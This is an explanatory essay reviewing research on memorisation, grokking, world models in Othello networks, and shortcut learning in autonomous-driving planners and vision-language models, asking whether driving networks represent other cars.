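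Feldman argues that good learners may have to memorise. Many datasets have a long tail of rare cases that each appear only once or twice. If the data contain a single three-wheeled delivery van, and nothing else in them indicates how to classify it, memorising that van gives the network its best chance of classifying the next one correctly. The network will also memorise mistakes because, as *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, points out, a wrongly labelled picture and a valid but rare one look alike statistically. Feldman's result concerns classification, and another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cautions that it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets. But traffic has a long tail, so some memorisation in a driving network would be unsurprising and might be useful. *Memorizing Long-tail Data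 Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare cases can help a network handle new combinations of them.

### How much a network can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured storage in bits. On their definition, a network has memorised a string if you can use the network to write the string in fewer bits. Some of the saving may come from general knowledge, since a network that can add doesn't need to have stored a particular sum. They count only the rest of the saving as unintended memorisation.

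Morris and colleagues trained networks on random strings, which leave no general knowledge to learn. Each string had 64 symbols drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 64 × log₂ 2048 = 704 bits. If the trained network assigns a string probability p, the string can be written down in −log₂ p bits with the network's help, so the network has stored the difference, 704 + log₂ p bits. They added this up over all the strings and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). Storing each parameter at twice the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings.

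Suppose a driving network has 1 billion parameters and is trained on 10,000 hours of recorded driving. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 billion bits, or about 0.45 GB. Video at 5 megabits per second would take up about 22.5 TB, 50,000 times as much, so the network couldn't store the footage. A record of the drivers' actions would be much smaller. Two 8-bit control values, such as steering and acceleration, recorded ten times a second, would take up 0.72 GB. That is only 1.6 times the network's capacity, and because both values usually change slowly, a compressed version might well fit.

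Applying a figure from language models to driving is an assumption, and the figure depends on the task. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the same method to small networks that had to store one random label for each short input, and found a capacity of only about 0.785 bits per parameter. That task is arguably closer to driving, where a pure memoriser would store one response for each image. At that rate, the billion-parameter network would hold about 0.1 GB, or a seventh of the raw control values. A network ten times larger could hold all the control values, but still far less than the video. Limited capacity alone therefore can't rule out the possibility that a driving network stores *responses*.

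But a network can only use stored responses if it can recognise which situation it is in. Zhang's networks could tell their training pictures apart by any quirk of the pixels, because they only had to recognise those same pictures again. A driving network has to match each new frame with recorded ones that call for the same response, and similar pixels are a poor guide to which ones those are. Rain can change nearly every pixel in a picture of a car, while a distant car approaching on a side road changes only a few.

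A network that works as a lookup table could still use abstraction to find entries. A pattern of activity that stays the same for a car across changes of light and angle would be an efficient key. A cruder cue that happens to go with cars in the training data might also work, so calling the network a lookup table doesn't settle whether it uses abstraction.

Morris and colleagues also found signs that limited capacity encourages generalisation. Their networks trained on ordinary text began to do better on new passages once the dataset exceeded the networks' capacity. One explanation they mention is that a network that can't store every item separately has to share information between items. A driving network with far more footage than capacity is under similar pressure, although this doesn't determine what information it will share.

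### From stored sums to a method

Small networks trained on arithmetic show that training can go beyond memorising, and researchers have worked out what these networks do instead. The task is modular addition, or addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 gives 37, because the count starts again after 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. The network trains on some of them, and researchers test it on the rest. Song and Ye credit Power and colleagues (2022) with the finding that made the task popular: a network soon gets all its training sums right but fails on the others, and only much later gets those right too. This delayed success is called grokking.

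In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, after it had grokked. It had learned to treat numbers as angles. Let w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k between 1 and 112. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them by a rule from school trigonometry:

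cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

A similar rule gives the sine. The network then gives each possible answer c a score that behaves like cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct sum, and adding the scores for several values of k makes the correct answer stand out more. The method works just as well for pairs that were never in the training data.

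Nanda and colleagues then tested the network at earlier stages of training by removing either the values of k that the method relies on or everything else, and measuring how the errors changed. They found that the method had been growing steadily during the long period when the network still failed on held-out sums. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the stored answers as noise that obscured the general method until training had removed enough of them, at which point performance jumped. The training included a penalty on large weights, which favours the more efficient solution.

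So for part of the training, the same weights contained both memorised answers and a general method. The same could be true of a driving network, so evidence that it had memorised some of its drives would not show that it had learned nothing else.

Networks don't always memorise first, either. When Song and Ye trained transformers of many sizes on modular division, some small ones generalised without delay, although by their estimate these had enough capacity to store the training data. Larger networks memorised faster, so they tended to do that first. Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. They measured how long networks of each size took to fit random labels and how long they took to learn division. The size at which the two times were equal rose and fell with the size at which grokking (delayed generalisation) set in. The capacity to store the training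 data is therefore a poor predictor of whether a network will rely on memorisation.

Arithmetic is a favourable case, however, because it has an exact and compact rule, which traffic lacks. The network had not seen every pair, but it had most likely been trained on every number in some other pair. The result therefore doesn't counter Marcus's experiment with the even numbers, in which one digit never varied.

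### The board inside an Othello network

Othello is closer to driving, because the network has to track something that its input doesn't show directly. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares in the order of play, without the rules, the colours of the discs or the fact that the squares form a grid.

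On new games, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To check that it hadn't just stored games, the team trained a new network without any games that used one of the four possible opening moves, then tested it on games that began with that move. Its top choice was illegal 0.02 per cent of the time.

The team then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity. A probe with two layers was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on a network with random weights. A linear probe, which is simpler, had an error rate of more than 20 per cent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the more complex probe might therefore have computed the board itself from traces of the moves.

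Li and colleagues addressed the doubt by altering the network's activity until the probe's output for one disc changed, then checking which moves the network predicted. The predictions now fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if they had not changed. For boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

A second paper led by Nanda, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), showed why the linear probes had failed. The network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and a linear probe works when it uses those labels. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked this against a strict baseline, the board as it would look if no disc were ever flipped, and the linear probe still recovered 92 per cent of what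 the baseline left unexplained.

These results bear on two of the criteria for a concept of a car. The state of a disc depends on moves made long before, much as the position of a hatchback behind a bus depends on earlier frames, so the network has something like persistence over time. The interventions show that it also uses the board in its decisions. The impossible boards matter for Chollet's argument too, because the network responded correctly to an arrangement of discs that it can't have met in training, even though its weights stayed fixed.

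*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) complicates this result by pointing to evidence that the network computes the board from a large collection of local rules. For example, if somebody has just played on square A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Where a person learns how flipping works once and applies it anywhere on the board, the network seems to have learned many such rules that together nearly always give the right board.

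Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello would use the board position when learning a new task. They gave the networks small tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board, and checked whether each network gave the same answer for different games that had led to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.703. The same design without Othello training scored 0.708, so learning the game had not helped it by this measure. Some other designs did improve, one of them from 0.228 to 0.632. When the team trained networks to output the whole board, the networks often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged, so they recovered what their original task required but not always the rest of the board.

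Vafa and colleagues studied a network that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly. When they trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a different false law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. A driving network might similarly represent little about cars beyond what affects the next few seconds of steering.

The choice of training data also made a large difference. In an earlier paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues compared the Othello network trained on random games with one trained on championship games. The network trained on random games passed their tests of whether it had recovered the structure of the game. The championship network failed them, and it went wrong immediately when they replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. Recorded human driving resembles the championship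 games, since good drivers, like good players, avoid most possible situations. But the championship collection contained only about 140,000 games, compared with 20 million random ones, so that network may have failed because it had too little data.

### Correct outputs from fractured parts

Kumar and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about what is inside a network from its correct behaviour. Their main experiment uses very small networks that each draw one picture by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred such networks by repeatedly choosing the pictures they liked best, with no fixed target, and one lineage had produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network, with the same layout but new random weights, to reproduce that skull pixel by pixel.

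The two skulls look the same, but the networks draw them differently. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and the network uses mostly the same parts to draw the left and right halves of the skull. Changing a single weight may widen the mouth or close one eye, but the skull stays recognisable. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing a weight produces a meaningless distortion. Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation fractured, because separate parts of the network handle what should be one regularity, and entangled, because parts that should be independent interfere with each other.

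A fractured driving network might have one mechanism for cars ahead on a motorway and another for cars parked in town. Both could work perfectly, and the network would seem competent in ordinary traffic. But if it had learned from parked cars in town that doors can open into traffic, it would not apply this to a car stopped on a hard shoulder. It would fall short in connecting the properties of cars and in applying them to new cases, but these problems would show up only in unusual situations.

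The skull is weak evidence that driving networks have fractured representations. The skull network was trained on every pixel of a single picture, and nothing rewarded it for using the symmetry. A driving network is trained on a vast number of cars, and representing them in the same way saves capacity. Kumar and colleagues say that this kind of training need not lead to fracture, and they speculate that a network trained on many skulls might represent them in a unified way, perhaps through something like grokking. They also give the example of GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, which could add up pencils, pens and erasers but made mistakes with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 handled both, but they point out that you can't tell from better answers alone whether it had learned one way of counting or simply covered more cases.

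### What is left of "cannot"

The modular addition network refutes the broadest version of the critics' claim, that a trained network can only return stored responses. It computes sums that were not in its training data, using a method that can be written in one line. The Othello network counts against a narrower version, that a network trained only to predict the next step can't represent a hidden state of the world and use it. Neither network was given symbolic components or labels for what it came to represent.

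A critic who claims that driving networks cannot form the concept of a car now needs a premise specific to driving. For example, steering commands might carry too little information about cars, or recorded traffic might vary too little for a network to separate the direction a car faces from the direction it moves. These are reasonable suspicions about present training, but they better support the claim that networks have not formed the concept than the claim that they cannot. Similarly, the evidence of fractured representations is a good reason to doubt that a network that drives well has a single, connected concept of a car, but it gives no reason to think that training could never produce one.

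The storage calculation doesn't show that networks learn what a car is, either. A network that can't store all its footage has to compress it, and training will favour any compression that lowers the driving error. If a cue such as the brake lights of the vehicle ahead lowers the error nearly as much as a concept of a car would, the network may never need the concept.

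## Can a network drive well without representing other cars?

A network can learn what researchers call a shortcut, which is more than memorizing its training drives but less than forming a concept of a car. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data because of a coincidence in that data, and fails when the coincidence is absent. For example, a network might brake whenever two red lights brighten ahead, relying on the coincidence that vehicles usually show brake lights when they slow down. This rule would fail for the pickup towed backwards.

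If shortcuts can produce good driving, then good driving is weak evidence that a network represents cars.

### Following the vehicle ahead

Much everyday driving consists of following another vehicle, and this takes surprisingly little information. Let d be the gap to the vehicle ahead and v the closing speed, meaning how much faster the ego vehicle (the one the network drives) is going. If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, the ego vehicle has to lose v before the gap runs out, which takes a deceleration of at least

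a = v² / 2d.

If a car travelling at 25 m/s is 40 metres behind a lorry travelling at 15 m/s, the closing speed v is 10 m/s and the required deceleration a is 100/80 = 1.25 m/s², which is gentle braking. A car travelling at 10 m/s towards a sofa in the road 40 metres away would need the same deceleration.

A network with a camera may not even need the distance. An object of width W at distance d, approaching at speed v, takes up an angle of roughly θ = W/d in the image, and that angle grows at the rate θ′ = Wv/d². Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives θ/θ′ = d/v, which is the time left before contact and doesn't depend on the width. Any object whose image is 2 degrees wide and growing by half a degree per second will arrive in about 4 seconds.

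Engineers have built driving systems on such quantities. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) mentions a 2015 network that estimated measurements such as the distance to the preceding car, which a programmed controller could then use to drive on a motorway. A rule of this kind might even do better than a half-formed concept of a car. It would brake correctly for the towed pickup, at least while the pickup was in the ego vehicle's lane, because it doesn't depend on which way a vehicle faces. So when a network follows traffic smoothly for hours, we can conclude that it responds to distance and closing speed, or to something correlated with them, but not that it represents cars.

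A richer representation helps when something is about to change. Suppose a car in the next lane is going to cut in. This doesn't affect the gap in the ego vehicle's lane until the car crosses the line. Before that, its turn signal may be on, or it may be catching up with a slow lorry, which gives its driver a reason to move over. Imitation learning can reward a network for using these cues even if the human driver in the recording reacted late, because a network that outputs the next few seconds of its path has to predict the later braking too. The same applies to signs that somebody in a parked car is about to open the door.

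Anticipating such events lowers the average error by an amount that depends on how often they happen. If a door opens into the lane in one of every 5,000 training examples, and anticipating it would bring the planned path 1 metre closer to the human driver's, the average error falls by 0.2 millimetres. Predicting changes in the ego vehicle's speed slightly better could lower the average far more.

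### Scoring well without cameras

For several years, researchers compared planning networks mainly on nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 short recordings from Boston and Singapore. The test is open-loop, meaning that a network receives a recorded moment and outputs a path, but the path doesn't affect what happens next. The main score is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took over the next three seconds.

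In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a network that used no cameras or lidar. Its input was 21 numbers: the vehicle's last four positions and headings, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. It had around 280,000 weights, about as many as the steering network that Bojarski and colleagues trained in 2016. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a leading camera-based planner that also received data on the vehicle's own motion. The smaller network's paths hit something slightly more often than VAD's, in 0.19 per cent of cases against 0.14, a difference of only two or three cases out of 4,819. The collision count was also unreliable, because it used such a coarse grid that about 2 per cent of the human drivers' own paths registered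 as collisions.

Two of the inputs made the task easier than it sounds. The command came from the recording, so "left" meant that the human driver went on to move more than 2 metres to the left within three seconds. The past positions also came from the human driver, and Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed them in case they revealed the answer. Their version used only speed, acceleration, heading angle and the command, and still had an error of 0.35 metres. Continuing straight ahead at the current speed gave an error of 0.83 metres, lower than the 1.03 metres of the camera-based UniAD without data on its own motion.

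One reason is that 73.9 per cent of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead. Another is that the vehicle's motion already reflects the human driver's response to the scene. Suppose a driver doing 10 m/s sees a bus stopping and starts to slow at 2 m/s². In the next three seconds the car will cover 10 × 3 − ½ × 2 × 3² = 21 metres. A network can calculate this from the car's speed and acceleration without any information about the bus.

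Planners with cameras relied on the same shortcut. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, its detection of other vehicles collapsed, but its path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the images alone and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres. VAD could detect cars but made little use of that ability when planning on this test. The cameras still helped somewhat, since blanking the images raised the collision rate from 0.33 to 0.54 per cent. Li and colleagues also measured how often the planned path crossed the edge of the road. The network without cameras did worse than UniAD on this measure, at 2.93 per cent against 1.59 per cent.

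They also trained a simple camera-based planner with only the human driver's paths as supervision. Without data about the car's own motion, the planner's internal activity was concentrated on the area ahead of the vehicle. In a version trained on the same footage with own-motion data, which offered a shortcut, the activity was concentrated close to the vehicle and often behind it. The team concluded that this version had learned almost nothing useful from the images.

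The average score could even get worse when the planner learned something useful. When it was also trained to recognise the road layout, its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent. But its overall rate rose from 0.59 to 0.89 per cent, because it did worse on straight roads and turns made up only about 13 per cent of the test scenes.

Good scores on this benchmark are therefore almost no evidence about whether a network represents cars. They also don't show that a car could drive without sensing its surroundings, and Zhai and colleagues call their own network an "impractical toy". The benchmark is still in use. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists it among the common open-loop tests, alongside Waymo's newer WOD-E2E, which has a score based on human ratings as well as distance from the recorded path. The paper recommends treating all open-loop scores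 as auxiliary, because they cannot measure how a network's errors build up or whether it can recover from them. Measuring that requires a closed-loop test, in which the network's decisions move a vehicle, usually in simulation, and change what it meets next.

### Copying the wrong cause

A network that imitates drivers may learn what accompanies an action instead of what causes it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a thought experiment. A camera films the road and the dashboard, where a lamp comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on this video can learn to brake when the lamp is on. It will be wrong only when braking begins, which is a small share of the frames, so it will score well even on held-out recordings. On the road it never starts to brake, because the lamp comes on only after braking begins.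 Covering the dashboard in the training video forces the network to use something else, such as the pedestrian in front of the car.

Probability notation makes the mistake precise. In the recordings, P(brake | lamp on) is close to 1. But if somebody switched the lamp on by hand, the driver would brake no more often than usual:

P(brake | do(lamp on)) = P(brake),

where "do" means that someone has set the lamp deliberately. Imitation learning fits the probability in the recordings, whereas safe driving depends on how the driver would act if the usual link were broken.

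De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in video games by printing the player's previous action on the screen. In Pong, networks trained with this extra information matched held-out demonstrations better than networks without it, but played worse. They also reprint results from Wang and colleagues, who had trained networks to drive in *Grand Theft Auto V*. Adding the car's past positions improved the match to held-out human driving, but average collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49 and interventions from 1.30 to 2.94. The collision figures varied widely, so the exact ratio means little. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) gave the name "copycat problem" to cases where a network repeats the previous action. Researchers were still working on it in 2025, when *GABRIL* proposed using records of where people look to guide training.

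Bansal and colleagues at Waymo faced the copycat problem in ChauffeurNet, a network meant for a real car. Its input was a drawing of the scene from above, showing the road, the traffic lights, other road users as boxes and the car's own recent path as a trail of dots. The team explains that such a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail shows the car already slowing down, in which case it would never stop when driving by itself. They therefore removed the trail from half of the training examples, leaving only the car's current position.

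This was not enough to make a good driver. In 20 simulated encounters with a parked car, the network hit it about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it. The team then added training examples in which they had pushed the driven car off its recorded path, sometimes into a simulated collision, and a penalty for any overlap between its predicted position and another road user's. They also switched off the reward for imitation in a random half of the examples. The final network hit the parked car in 10 per cent of the runs, some of which began at too high a speed for it to steer around the car. On recorded drives, however, its paths were further from the human drivers' than the original network's were.

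The team also tested what made the final network stop. They ran 20 scenarios with and without other vehicles in the drawing, and the network behaved correctly every time. *Learning to Drive*, Waymo's account of the project, gives an example in which the car stops behind other vehicles and drives on once they are removed from the input. This is good evidence that the network uses other vehicles in its decisions. It is much weaker evidence that the network has learned the whole concept of a car, because a separate perception system had already found the vehicles and turned them into boxes, and the network needs only distance and closing speed to stop behind a box.

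Waymo also remarks that deep learning arguably "cannot build causal models by purely observing correlations" without testing alternatives in simulation. The critics had lacked a reason specific to driving data why a network might fail to form the concept of a car, and this gives them one. De Haan and colleagues likewise note that one cannot, in general, infer causes from observation alone. But the argument applies to training on passive recordings, and people don't learn to drive purely by watching either. It doesn't apply to networks that practise in a simulator, and ChauffeurNet improved when its makers altered the recordings.

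### Vehicles that should not matter

A network that responds to other vehicles may still respond to the wrong ones. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people to watch recordings from Waymo's vehicles and mark every car, cyclist or pedestrian that influenced the recording vehicle. Five people labelled each scene, and the team treated a road user as relevant if any of them had marked it. On average, only 13 per cent of road users were relevant. The team then deleted the rest from the data and had several networks forecast the recording vehicle's path again.

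Each network proposed six paths, and the team measured how far the best one was from the path the vehicle took. Since the deleted road users had not affected the driving, this error should have stayed the same. On average it changed by between 0.07 and 0.23 metres per case, or 25 to 38 per cent of the original error. Most forecasts barely changed, but some errors changed by more than a metre and a few by as much as 8 metres. For one network, 43 per cent of forecasts became more accurate, so its average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres.

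The networks distinguished relevant road users from irrelevant ones to some extent, since deleting relevant ones had nearly three times as much effect as deleting the same number of irrelevant ones. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the networks partly used parked cars to work out where the road was, even though the networks also had a map. Such a network would respond reliably to cars while treating many of them as a kind of road marking. The team also point out that a street with most of its traffic deleted may be unlike anything in the training data, so the unfamiliar scene may explain some of the change.

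### Answering without the picture

Vision-language models can take a different shortcut, because the wording of a question can suggest its answer. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) presents DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions and answers about driving scenes, and tests 12 models with clear pictures, 15 kinds of damaged picture, and black ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, scored 75.8 out of 100 on planning questions with the pictures and 73.2 without them. On multiple-choice questions about what was happening around the vehicle, it got 59.0 per cent right with the pictures and 59.5 per cent without. People who saw the pictures got 93.3 per cent.

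The questions often stated which camera an object appeared in and where it was in the image, so a model could guess from the question which way the object was moving. Another language model graded the written answers, and it could give a good mark to general advice such as keeping a safe distance. When Xie and colleagues said in the question that the image was damaged, most models became less accurate, and some replied that they could not tell from the image.

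Other models did rely on the pictures. The largest version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0 to 23.5 per cent on the same multiple-choice questions when the image was black. *DriveAction* (2025) also gives selected examples in which GPT-4.1 needed both visual and language information to answer correctly. All these models are now old, and the tests involved answering questions rather than driving. But the results are a reason not to assume that a model has used the image just because it describes traffic sensibly.

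### Do more data and better designs remove shortcuts?

Defenders of driving networks can reply that shortcuts come from flaws in the data and the scoring. If a network can reach a low error by extrapolating its own speed, training does little to make it learn more. They can argue that more varied data and harder tests would change that.

Some evidence supports them. As Roelofs and colleagues trained the same design on more of their data, its errors shrank, and the effect of deleting irrelevant road users on its forecasts shrank proportionally more. Deleting some stationary road users at random during training also made the forecasts less sensitive to such deletions. Design matters too. *PixelPilot* (2026) reports that two earlier driving models, OmniDrive and Impromptu-VLA, do much better with only data on the car's own motion than with only images. PixelPilot, which separates planning from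 converting the plan into three dimensions, does better with only images, with an error of 0.71 metres compared with 0.90 metres from own-motion data alone. However, this is an open-loop result.

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) found the speed shortcut in a modern system, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, which writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. They built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the lane. A linear probe on the model's visual activity detected the obstacle almost without error, yet 58.1 per cent of the planned paths ran into it. In closed-loop simulation, where the model could keep correcting its plan, a stationary car in the lane raised the share of runs with a frontal collision from about one in four to about four in five. Stopping would have taken a deceleration of no more than 1.4 m/s².

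To find out what controlled the plan, the team removed one input at a time on recorded drives. Removing the speed history changed the planned motion along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The cameras had a much larger relative effect on sideways motion. The written reasoning had very little influence on speed. In another simulated test, the team turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead until it stood across the lane. The share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

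The model could plan a stop. Cercola and colleagues pushed each path away from the obstacle as the model generated it, without changing the model's weights, and the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent. At new locations, they got most of the same benefit by reading the obstacle's position from the model's own activity. So the information was present and usable, but had too little effect on the driving. There were six kinds of obstacle, so the probe shows that the model represented something in the way, but not necessarily a car. The study covers only one model and mostly simulated hazards. It didn't vary the amount of training data or the model's size, so it can't show whether scale weakens the shortcut.

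More data might remove some shortcuts but leave this one. The number of cars in a distant car park has no lasting connection with how somebody drives past it, so any link between the two should weaken as recordings accumulate. But a car's present speed helps predict its speed a second later in every recording. This link becomes unreliable when a moving car has to brake for something stationary in its path, and Cercola and colleagues point out that ordinary recordings contain few such moments because human drivers usually avoid them. Another million hours of careful driving would mostly repeat the same pattern. To weaken this link, engineers need examples, which they can make in simulation, where the same speed history leads to different correct actions depending on what is in the road.

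## Does a driving network predict what other vehicles will do, and plan by it?

Because shortcuts can produce good driving, some researchers look for predictions about other vehicles inside the network instead of inferring them from its behaviour. Suppose a van in the next lane is closing on a parked lorry. A driver who expects the van to pull into their lane will slow down before it does. To do the same, a network needs two abilities, which researchers have to test separately. It has to link the van's present motion to where the van will be in a few seconds (connected properties), and that expected position has to affect the network's own path (use in decisions).

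### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the usual tool for the first test. They compared their probes to thermometers, because a probe takes a reading without changing the network. The procedure is:

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on many recorded scenes. For each scene, save the activity h of one layer, together with the fact of interest, such as where the van was one second later.
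3. Train a classifier to work out the fact from the activity. It computes softmax(Wh + b), and training adjusts only W and b. Each row of W gives one possible answer a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.
4. Test the classifier on scenes that it was not trained on.
5. Train a second classifier of the same kind on the network's raw input, and compare the two.

The comparison matters because a probe's score means little by itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Alain and Bengio found that a probe can score well even on a network that has learned nothing. In an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, with random weights, the probe's error fell from 8 to 2 per cent after the first few layers. In traffic, a van travelling at 15 m/s on a straight road will move about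 15 metres in a second, and a classifier may be able to predict that from the input alone.

If a simple classifier scores better on a layer's output than on the raw input, that means the network has already done some of the calculation needed to get the answer. The network can't have added information about the scene, since a layer only transforms what it receives.

A probe can also read information that the network doesn't use. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained language networks on data where some property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the networks' activity. In an example from driving, Cercola and colleagues could detect the obstacle from activity inside Alpamayo, even though its planned paths ran into it.

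### Where will that vehicle be in a second?

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, applied the method to three networks. The first learned by imitating recorded drivers, and the second by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The third, SMART, predicts the paths of several vehicles at once. All three trained on Waymo's nine-second recordings, which have ten time steps per second. For the first two networks, the team left out scenes with traffic lights or overpasses, which the simulator could not handle. They varied the number of remaining scenes used for training, from 100 to 80,000 for the imitation network and from 100 to 10,000 for the reinforcement-learning network, to see whether predictions improved along with the driving.

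Each of these networks received the surrounding vehicles as a list of separate objects and didn't have to find cars in an image, so the study doesn't test whether a network can recognize a car across different appearances. According to the paper, the input to the first two networks included each vehicle's speed, length and width, whether it had collided, and the relative coordinates of its goal. If the networks did receive other vehicles' goals, they had strong evidence about the future that a camera couldn't provide. That is another reason to consider the probe's gain over the raw input and not just its score.

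The probe predicted which cell of an 8 × 8 grid around the ego vehicle would contain a given vehicle in one, two, three or four seconds. Each cell measured 12.5 by 12.5 metres, and a traffic lane is about 3.5 metres wide, so a van could cut in front of the ego vehicle without leaving its cell. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the grid may blur such details.

They scored the probes with macro F1. For each cell, P is the share of the probe's predictions for that cell that are right, and R is the share of vehicles ending up there that the probe predicts correctly. The cell's score is 2PR/(P + R). The overall score is the average over all cells, so a rarely occupied cell counts as much as a busy one. The table shows how many percentage points the probes on the two driving networks gained over probes on the raw input.

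| Training scenes | Imitation, 1 s ahead | Imitation, 4 s ahead | Reinforcement learning, 1 s ahead | Reinforcement learning, 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.8 |
| 80,000 | 6.1 | 1.6 | not trained | not trained |

The imitation network learned something from training about where other vehicles were going, but the gain stopped growing at about 10,000 scenes. The probe's overall score for surrounding vehicles stayed below 10 per cent, whereas a probe for the ego vehicle's future position scored above 50 per cent. SMART did about as well as the imitation network at one second ahead and kept its advantage over the raw input at four seconds.

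The reinforcement-learning network drove best after training on 10,000 scenes. It then hit another vehicle in 2.3 per cent of runs, compared with 7.3 per cent for the imitation network trained on 80,000, but its four-second gain had disappeared. Good driving in this simulator apparently didn't require four-second predictions that a linear probe could read. The raw-input probe also did better in the reinforcement-learning setting, perhaps because vehicles controlled by the same network behave predictably, leaving less to gain.

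Low scores don't prove that the predictions were missing. Linear probes failed on the Othello network until researchers trained them to detect whose disc was on a square instead of its colour. A driving network might similarly record another vehicle's future position relative to its lane, or as time until contact, and a probe trained to predict its grid cell could miss this.

The gains also depended on what the other vehicle was doing. For the imitation network trained on 80,000 scenes, the probe's accuracy at one second was 11.5 points above the raw-input probe's for vehicles going straight, 8.3 for turning vehicles and 5.2 for reversing ones. The network could produce much of this pattern by extending each vehicle's current motion in a straight line. It would then have connected two properties, a vehicle's motion and its next position, but the connection would be weak because it would hold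 equally well for a rolling barrel. Reversing vehicles made up less than 1 per cent of the recordings. Like the towed pickup, they move in a different direction from the one they face, so the small gain for them is some reason to doubt that the network had separated the two directions.

### Which vehicles matter?

To test whether the networks ignored most of the traffic around them, as a driver does, Jeon and colleagues compared the probe's advantage for each vehicle with that vehicle's distance from the ego vehicle one second later. After training on 100 scenes, there was little relation between the two. Networks trained on 10,000 or more had learned to discount distant traffic, since the advantage was clearly larger for vehicles that would be close. But among nearby vehicles, it was no larger for those coming closer than for those moving away, even though the approaching ones were more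 likely to hit the ego vehicle.

The team then deleted other vehicles at random from 10,000 held-out scenes. When the ego vehicle was alone, it left the road more often and made less progress towards its goal, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. Training on more scenes reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Jeon and colleagues conclude that the networks relied partly on the mere presence of other vehicles. Roelofs and colleagues had suspected something similar of their forecasters, and their caveat also applies here because the recordings contain few scenes with only one vehicle. Under either explanation, the networks handled new cases badly, whereas someone who learned to drive in a busy city doesn't drift off the road when there is no traffic.

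In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in networks that forecast the path of one chosen vehicle. They measured how much each surrounding road user helped or harmed the forecast with the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in error from adding that road user, across every possible order of adding them all.

Suppose the forecast error is 1.00 with no other vehicles in the input, 0.80 with only a bus, 1.10 with only a taxi, and 0.85 with both. Adding the bus changes the error by −0.20 if it comes first and by −0.25 if it comes second, so its value is the average, −0.225, which means it improves the forecast. The taxi's changes are +0.10 and +0.05, so its value is +0.075, which means it makes the forecast worse. The two values add up to −0.15, the total change from 1.00 to 0.85.

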